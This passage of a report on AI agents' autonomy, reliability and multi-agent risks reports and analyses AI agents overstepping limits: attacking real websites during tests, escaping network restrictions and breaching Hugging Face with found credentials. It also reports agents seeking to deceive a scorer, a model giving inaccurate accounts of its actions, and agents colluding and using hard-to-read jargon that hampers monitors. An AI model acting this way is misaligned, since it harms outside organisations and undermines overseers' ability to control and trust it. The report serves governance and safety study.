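| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks about her preferences and draws on her knowledge |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it fails or reaches a risky step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read its log or switch it off |

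A developer could run a weak model at level 5 or a strong one at level 1. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. At level 4, people may approve requests without thinking about them, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem.

### Reliability on long tasks

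METR's headline figure is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, and few businesses would hand over their accounts at those odds. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple way to estimate the horizon at higher success rates. His model assumes that an agent has the same chance of ruining the attempt in each minute of the task, counted in the time a person would need. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25 per cent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. In symbols,

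*P* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5, which comes to 0.322*h* for 80 per cent and 0.0145*h* for 99 per cent. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more. With *h* at 16 hours, the model predicts a horizon of about 5 hours at 80 per cent success and 14 minutes at 99 per cent.

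METR measured an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, about 40 per cent shorter than Ord's model predicts. If the true 50 per cent horizon is longer than 16 hours, the gap is wider. Older AI systems show the same pattern. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that their 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons, whereas Ord's model implies a factor of about three. Ord's model therefore overestimates how reliable agents are on the shorter tasks where people most need reliability.

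Ord has since changed his mind and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that uses a more flexible curve, the Weibull, *P* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. A person with the same 50 per cent horizon as an agent would therefore do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

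The choice of curve matters a lot at high success rates. The bottom two rows of this table use curves that pass through both of METR's values for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Curve | 80 per cent horizon | 99 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | about 5 hours | 14 minutes |
| METR's own curve | 3 hours 6 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| Weibull | 3 hours 6 minutes | about 2 minutes |

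The curves can differ much more when researchers fit them to METR's full results. Ord gives an example in which the Weibull's 99 per cent horizon is a twentieth of the other curve's, and calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

### Does an agent become safer as it goes on?

A falling failure rate would favour long unsupervised runs, since an agent that had survived the first few hours would be less likely to fail in the next. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish that the rate falls. Suppose half the tasks in a set carry a 5 per cent risk of failure per hour and the other half 50 per cent. In the first hour, 27.5 per cent of all attempts fail. Most surviving attempts are at the easier tasks, so only about 20.5 per cent of them fail in the second hour and 15 per cent in the third. The overall rate falls even though the rate within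 every task is constant. Zhao proves that when the 80 per cent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 per cent one, as it is for Claude Mythos Preview, a curve like METR's fits constant, falling and rising failure rates within tasks equally well.

Repeated attempts at the same task help test whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant within each task, the agent should succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one attempt at a similar two-hour task. In METR's older data, five frontier models succeeded in both attempts more often than this, which suggests that their failure rate rises during a task. The result assumes that the attempts are independent, and in the newer data it depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also allows another explanation, that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty.

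*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents' failure rate rose as they worked, with performance collapsing in as few as 16 self-directed steps. If this holds generally, frequent checks would be more useful late in a job than at the start.

METR found in 2025 that 50 and 80 per cent horizons doubled at nearly the same rate. If the 99 per cent horizon does too, it needs about six doublings to grow from 14 minutes to 16 hours, or about nine from 2 minutes. Counting from March 2026, it would reach 16 hours around April 2028 if it starts at 14 minutes and doubles every four months, or at the end of 2030 if it starts at 2 minutes and doubles every 196 days, METR's slower rate. These are rough estimates. Both dates lie beyond the year or two for which the trend is a reasonable guide, and they apply only to tasks like METR's.

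### How much freedom users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied millions of interactions with its models and measured how long Claude Code worked after an instruction before it stopped. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest runs (the top 0.1 per cent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users trusting the agent more and taking on more ambitious projects. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. These times are only loosely comparable with METR's horizons, because an agent may do five hours of human work in much less time.

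New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. Across Anthropic's wider service for developers, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually undo mistakes.

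In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that approving requests had become a habit, since users accepted 97 per cent of them.

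The company tested this with 1,053 paid software testers. In each session, one of the requests for approval was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They had no data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work, but the 97 per cent acceptance rate suggests that real users don't check very closely either.

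The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still get through. He also wants more independent evidence that the system resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. The gain would also shrink if people used agents much more as a result. Human reviewers missed almost eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did, so a firm that switched to auto mode and gave its agents eight times as much work would let through about as many as before.

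Businesses are already using agents this way. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight, and Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic launched agents that don't wait for instructions. Anthropic's agent, Duet, is roughly at level 4. According to The Standard's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*, it monitors a user's connected apps and can make purchases, but needs approval for sensitive actions.

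### Internal deployment

Developers can use a new model themselves for weeks or months before outsiders can examine it. This internal deployment gives the most capable models access to valuable systems, including the code and computers used to produce the next model. It also lets developers find problems while few people depend on the model.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic employees' agents were working about six hours for every hour worked by a person. In research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (Financial Express). Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions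 was spent waiting for a human. The amount of reading and the time spent waiting both put a company under pressure to check less.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact, and notified every agency involved.

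METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. A developer that relied only on its own monitoring might never have learned of the monitoring gap, because missing records would have looked the same as no trouble.

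### Incidents in tests and training

The most serious single-agent incidents at Anthropic began in April 2026, during tests of its models' hacking skills. The company told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and the package ran on 15 systems. An internal research model also attacked outside systems.

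Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. It disclosed three incidents a week later and found a fourth in September after searching 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It notified everyone affected. The incidents are weak evidence of intent to escape, because the models had been told that nothing was real. They are much stronger evidence that detection was slow, because the earliest went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that now blocks attempts to escape a test or use unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person.

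OpenAI has had similar problems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions that an experimental model accessed a database belonging to Australia's health system. As part of a wider review of its models' activity since July, the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to attack other organisations' software suppliers without permission, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. With OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, it did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater skill probably explains part of the increase, since a less capable model may try the same attack and fail.

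### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended automatic monitoring to more of its models' tool use. The monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computation it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert indicated a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff would then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm or pause the work.

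On 20 September an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, well within the target, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. Better detection would have made little difference, because the delay came after the alert. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models.

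During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes a company statement that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That leaves open whether a more determined agent could find one.

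OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI found it hard to balance these qualities. An agent that works alone for a day has to get past obstacles, and it may treat a missing permission as one of them. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead.

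### What people gain, and what they lose

The gains in output seem real, but their value is hard to measure. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per Anthropic engineer rose about fivefold, and deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7-fold. Researchers who followed the same employees over time also found that output rose. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that writing more code doesn't necessarily make the code better. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, though keen users may have been more productive anyway.

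Users are also giving AI agents wider permissions. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. When an agent has broad access, a small misunderstanding can cause a large loss. At Anthropic, auto mode once stopped Claude from deleting work, which would have shut down hundreds of chips during training.

People may also lose the skills they need to supervise. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that many of the 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2025 worried about losing the ability to write and critique code. The share of junior staff among the company's technical hires has since fallen from 27 to 9 per cent, so fewer people there are learning to do the work before they check it. A law firm in another Anthropic study found that its junior lawyers learned less once AI wrote the first drafts. HeadTopics'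 *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* reports that the firm responded by having junior and senior lawyers correct the drafts together. This gives junior lawyers some of the practice back but uses up some of the time saved.

### When longer runs would be justified

Reversible work is the easiest case. Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon does a 16-hour job in 16 equal pieces, and someone checks each piece and has the agent redo any that fail. Under Ord's constant-rate model, each piece succeeds about 96 per cent of the time, so the job needs fewer than 17 attempts on average. Without the checks, the job fails half the time. This works only if the checks catch the failures and the owner can undo them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

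Narrow permissions limit the damage when a check misses something. To protect against malicious instructions, Willison recommends running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The shop's agent needs to read invoices and edit records, but it doesn't need the bank account password. An engineer can enforce that limit without predicting what the agent will try.

Before an AI system does irreversible work unsupervised, tests need to show that it succeeds as often as the job requires. Supporting a claim of 99 per cent success takes about 300 attempts without a failure, on tasks as long and varied as the real ones. METR said in 2025 that it had too few tasks to measure time horizons confidently even at a 95 per cent success rate. Until someone runs such tests on bookkeeping, the shop owner could still let her agent work alone all night on a copy of the accounts, and delete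 the copy in the morning if the totals were wrong.

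## What changes when many AI agents work together?

A group of AI agents can do things that none of them could do alone, and can fail in ways that testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, so the incident is good evidence of what numbers and communication can add.

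### Copies, markets and networks

The simplest collective is one model directing copies of itself. OpenAI trains its frontier models to launch a few subagents, divide a job among them and exchange results through a tool the company provides. The shop's agent could have one copy read the invoices and another read the bank statements. All the copies work for one owner, who can in principle see everything they write.

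Agents with different owners can also meet in a market. The shop's agent might ask ten suppliers' agents for prices, and shared technical standards for communication make this easier. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such markets by whether someone designed them or they arose unplanned, and by how freely they connect to the human economy. In an unplanned and fully open market, agents would take part in the existing economy. A regulator might instead require agents for high-risk work to trade in a sealed market first.

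A loose network of agents might become generally capable even if no single agent in it is. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this possibility patchwork AGI. In its example, one agent has to produce a financial analysis that no agent in the group could do alone. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends, then combines the results.

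Tomašev and colleagues make a mainly economic argument. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialist agents, and progress comes from better ways of routing work among them. General capability could then build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. There would be no release date and no single model to test. The researchers suggest watching for groups that regularly solve tasks no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

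The hypothesis also assumes that single agents are weak, which is now a dated assumption. The paper puts most models' time horizons on software tasks below three hours, but the best models now have far longer ones. As single models improve, there is less reason to combine them into a patchwork, so a single general system seems at least as likely to come first. The argument about cost still holds, and a large group of agents would be hard to oversee whether or not it counted as AGI.

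### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two of the shop's agents pay the same invoice because neither knows what the other has done |
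| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Hundreds of shops' agents query a supplier so often, each trying to get scarce stock first, that its website fails |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people don't want them to | Rival shops' pricing agents keep prices high |

In the conflict example, every agent does what its owner wants, so aligning each one more closely with its owner wouldn't help. Agents can also collude without communicating with each other. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the general problem as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

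### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working break-in. To pass, an agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with its usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

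Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that it could leave notes for other agents on a shared service for installing software, so it asked for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

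The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that a scorer would read their records and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer. METR understands that OpenAI never used such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

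On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them. The next day, agents broke into the company's systems. They gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories and some other private data. METR found that of 533 agents that had already been exchanging messages for at least four hours, over 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

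### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model was involved, according to Axios's *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

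On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere online. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day and later paused some of its training.

OpenAI could have noticed earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an earlier message board that ExploitGym agents were using, but the staff let the test continue. After an outage on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over the software service. They replaced the service, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The new message board appeared a day later.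 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on.

The staff had fixed a security flaw, but the agents still tended to look for one another. OpenAI later found that training sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels, and that the more serious cases rose sharply during one of the research model's training runs. It thinks this behavior developed from training with the official collaboration tool. OpenAI reports that, in a preliminary test, its normal product instructions and software cut the tendency to break into outside systems by a factor of more than 100. If further tests confirm this, customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way, but developers will still need to test models without those protections.

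### Why the agents did it

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. About 60 per cent seemed mainly interested in the scorer, and roughly 30 per cent in solutions or other agents' records. In both accounts the agents wanted a passing score. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because METR didn't check the model's classifications closely and found the two motives hard to separate.

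Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, so a wish to pass doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. One that did so wrote in its reasoning that it "should obey" the collective.

Many agents also wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then took part anyway. One refused. Another found credentials for a cloud service and, though no person had given it permission, reasoned that it was free to explore them because no other agent had asked it to wait. A test of one agent working alone would miss this risk.

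### What the numbers added

Individual agents made the main breakthroughs. One found the credentials, another was the first to extract confidential data, and a third was the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's systems. Given enough time and luck, a single agent of the same ability could perhaps have carried out most steps of the attack.

With more agents, an attack depends less on luck. Suppose each agent has only a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a way in. If 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent. The message board then made each discovery available to the whole group. After an agent first ran code inside Hugging Face, the group took less than 13 hours to gain high-level access to several parts of the company's infrastructure.

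Some experiments required a group, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer and so can't observe how the scorer treats it. Agents close to the end of their budgets got around this by leaving behind programs that sent information to the others. METR judges that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have matched some of the group's results, even if it had run for a very long time.

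The group was also wasteful. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR is unsure how much of the coordination helped.

### When copies check one another

A developer might try to make agents safer by having them review one another's work. If three independent reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Out of 10,000 faults, 10 would get through. If the reviewers are copies that all miss the same faults, the second and third find nothing new, and 1,000 would get through.

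Real copies probably fall between these extremes. Suppose every copy misses the same 5 per cent of faults, and each also misses some others at random, for a total of 10 per cent. About 5 per cent of faults would then get past all three copies, which is 50 times the rate for three independent reviewers. Adding more copies could never bring it below 5 per cent.

The July records suggest that copies often think alike. Two agents came up with the idea of a personal mailbox about five hours apart, and METR believes the second didn't get it from the first. The shared mistake about the scorer is weaker evidence of a common blind spot, because the agents read one another's messages and could have spread the error that way.

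METR's investigation provides a more direct example. Its staff had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had described the change as harmless. The first reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer, asked to check the first, said it might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

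This single case doesn't show how often the problem occurs. To measure the effect, researchers could plant known faults and compare which ones are missed by copies of the same model, by related models and by models from other companies. Even models from different companies probably share some blind spots, because they learn from much of the same human writing.

### Jargon and silent messages

The agents' messages were hard for outsiders to follow. The agents packed task names, requests and abbreviations into single strings and gave ordinary words special meanings. For instance, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen a flag it shouldn't have. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. METR suggests that they shared the necessary context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

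The agents probably used jargon mainly for convenience, because the message board limited the length of each entry, but it still made oversight harder. They also split files across many entries, and METR decoded only 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified. On 13 July the agents began signing some messages cryptographically to prevent one agent from impersonating another.

Copies of one model could exchange the numbers their networks compute, much as latent reasoning passes them from one step to the next within a single model. Because the copies have the same weights, one can use another's numbers directly, while a different model would need some kind of translator. For example, one copy could read a year of invoices and pass on what it had computed, so the others wouldn't have to read them.

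Overseers would find it much harder to investigate an attack if agents exchanged internal numbers instead of text. METR reconstructed the July attack by searching messages for words, sorting them by topic and matching them to the reasoning of the agents that wrote them. Nobody can search a list of internal numbers for a company's name, and probes would recover only part of the lost information. Developers could allow only text between agents, at some loss of speed. They would have to enforce the rule with technical controls, because the July agents built their channel from a service that nobody had intended for messages.

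### What groups do well

Dividing work among agents can make AI cheaper and faster. Twenty agents can search a large archive at once, and a specialist agent can do routine work for less than a frontier model would cost. Each agent also needs fewer permissions. In the shop, the agent that reads suppliers' emails wouldn't need permission to make payments.

Groups of agents may be easier to govern in one respect. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people can observe and regulate transactions between agents, whereas the reasoning inside a single network is opaque. The July message board partly supports this, since investigators could read the record it left. Agents can also restrain one another. One July agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the others to consent or veto. METR reports that ethical concerns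 stopped the plan.

### Identity, limits, liability and group tests

Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent in a market, including those created by other agents, should have an identity that nobody can forge, tied to a legally responsible owner. Such identities would have saved Hugging Face several days of uncertainty only if it had refused access to agents without them, since the attackers used real people's credentials.

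They also suggest small charges on transactions between agents, limits on how often agents can act, and circuit breakers that slow or stop activity when it looks dangerous. A charge alone would probably do little against a well-funded group. At one cent each, the 70,000 messages and files would have cost $700, while METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate them. An automatic stop looks more useful, because in June the alert worked but staff let the test continue. For agents that shouldn't be communicating at all, a single message could trigger the stop.

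Another proposal is a deposit that the agent loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. That overseer would need to differ enough from the agents to avoid sharing their blind spots. Safety checks also cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more.

Liability was comparatively simple in July because all the agents belonged to one company, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* still predicted that the case would raise questions about it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, so a rule that required intent might leave a victim without compensation. If 700 agents had belonged to 50 owners, and each had contributed a small, apparently harmless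 step, a court would also have to decide how to divide the blame. Hammond and colleagues call for work on liability for harm that no single system caused.

They also want developers to test groups of agents, including for collusion and for dangerous abilities that appear only in combination. Nobody could test every group, because twenty different agents can form 190 pairs, 1,140 trios and more than a million groups in all, before counting multiple copies. Testers would have to concentrate on likely combinations and monitor groups in real use. Tests of groups would also need stronger isolation than tests of one agent, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

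## Where will AI run, and who will be able to run it?

The most capable AI systems will probably still run in a few companies' data centres in 2036. But if recent patterns hold, anyone who can rent a powerful server will be able to run a model of similar ability within months of each system's release, and a smaller model that matches it may fit on a home computer within about a year. Falling prices, open-weight models and training over the internet spread AI more widely. However, systems now use much more computation to answer each request, which favours whoever owns the most chips.

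### More computation for each answer

Developers can get better answers from a finished model in two main ways. They can let it reason for longer, so that it writes 50,000 tokens before answering instead of 500. They can also run many attempts at once and keep the best. If each attempt at a proof has a 5 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one correct proof. Repeated attempts work well for proofs because a program can recognise a correct one. With a business plan, the software has to rely on a vote or another model's rating, so extra attempts help much less.

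*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that increasing inference compute on a task tenfold can improve performance as much as scaling up pretraining by 3 to 10 times. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a factor of a few hundred or a few thousand. Ord argues that the effect on governance depends on whether companies use the extra compute to serve customers or to train the next model.

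Suppose AI developers use their computation to serve customers, and each copy of a new model needs 100 times as much computation to run. Chips that could have run a million copies would run only 10,000, so the model would have less effect in its first months. The first systems to match human workers might even cost more than the workers. Stolen or published weights would also be worth less, because whoever ran them would have to pay for the chips.

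Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few answers. Someone looking for help with a biological weapon could spend heavily on a handful of questions, and with that much spending per question, more models could give a dangerous answer. Something similar has already happened with software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

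If companies use the computation for training instead, they could have a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and its final network played at a professional level even without searching ahead. In October 2025 Ord knew of no company that had made the method work for language models. If one did, the new model would do inside its layers the reasoning that the old one had written down, so monitors would have less to read. A company could also keep improving its models in private, since the EU's duties begin only when the company puts a model on the market.

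Ord's first scenario assumes that pretraining stays near the level of GPT-5 while inference compute grows. Pretraining hasn't stayed at that level, since OpenAI's newer models are still getting better at predicting text. Ord has also become more cautious in his wording. His original version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warned that the shift to inference could "derail" governance based on training compute, while the October version says it could "potentially undermine" it.

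### The price of a token and the price of a job

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. But newer models often write more tokens to do the same job, so the price of the job can fall by less. If the price per token falls 50-fold but the model writes 20 times as many tokens, the price of the job falls only 2.5-fold.

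The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured both prices in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with slightly older closed models of similar ability.

| Models compared | Cost of a run of 100 million tokens | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
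| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 was 1.8 times cheaper per run but 2.5 times cheaper per completed task. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 71 times cheaper per run but only 45 times cheaper per task. Token price was therefore a poor guide to the cost of a completed task in both cases, though the per-run and per-task figures come from different kinds of test.

The cheaper models do save money per task, but AISI's comparison probably overstates how much, because it counted only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. If DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per attempt on a harder task and succeeded once in 50 attempts, each success would cost $14, more than Claude Opus 4.5's average. AISI also used advertised prices, which may not reflect what the computation costs to provide.

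### How closely open-weight models follow

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

1. For each day, Epoch finds the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. It resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score, to allow for chance.
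3. It counts the open model as level with an earlier leading model if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples.
4. It finds the latest date on which the leading model met this test, and counts the days since then.

The 5 per cent rule favours open models. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On hacking skills alone, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, and Epoch's October estimate was six to seven.

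The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train for, and suggests that the lag is almost twice what public benchmarks show. Companies also hold back some of their best closed models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and Epoch's index leaves out models that nobody outside the company can test.

When the closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the index yaroslavvb used, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51. The lag measures how long ago closed models scored 51. Open models may take more or less time than that to reach 60.

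#### Distillation

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. A developer with access to the stronger model's weights can train the new model to match the probability the stronger one gives to every possible token. An outsider sees only the text of the stronger model's answers but can still train on that. At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

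Distillation helps a follower most with skills visible in the stronger model's answers, such as laying out a proof or using a tool. It works less well if the stronger model's developer hides the full chain of thought, and it can't by itself take a follower far beyond that model. Distillation would therefore tend to shorten the lag without removing it. A follower can also improve through its own post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as attributing all of that model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model. An open-weight base can thus become much more capable after release without another large training run.

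#### Models on personal devices

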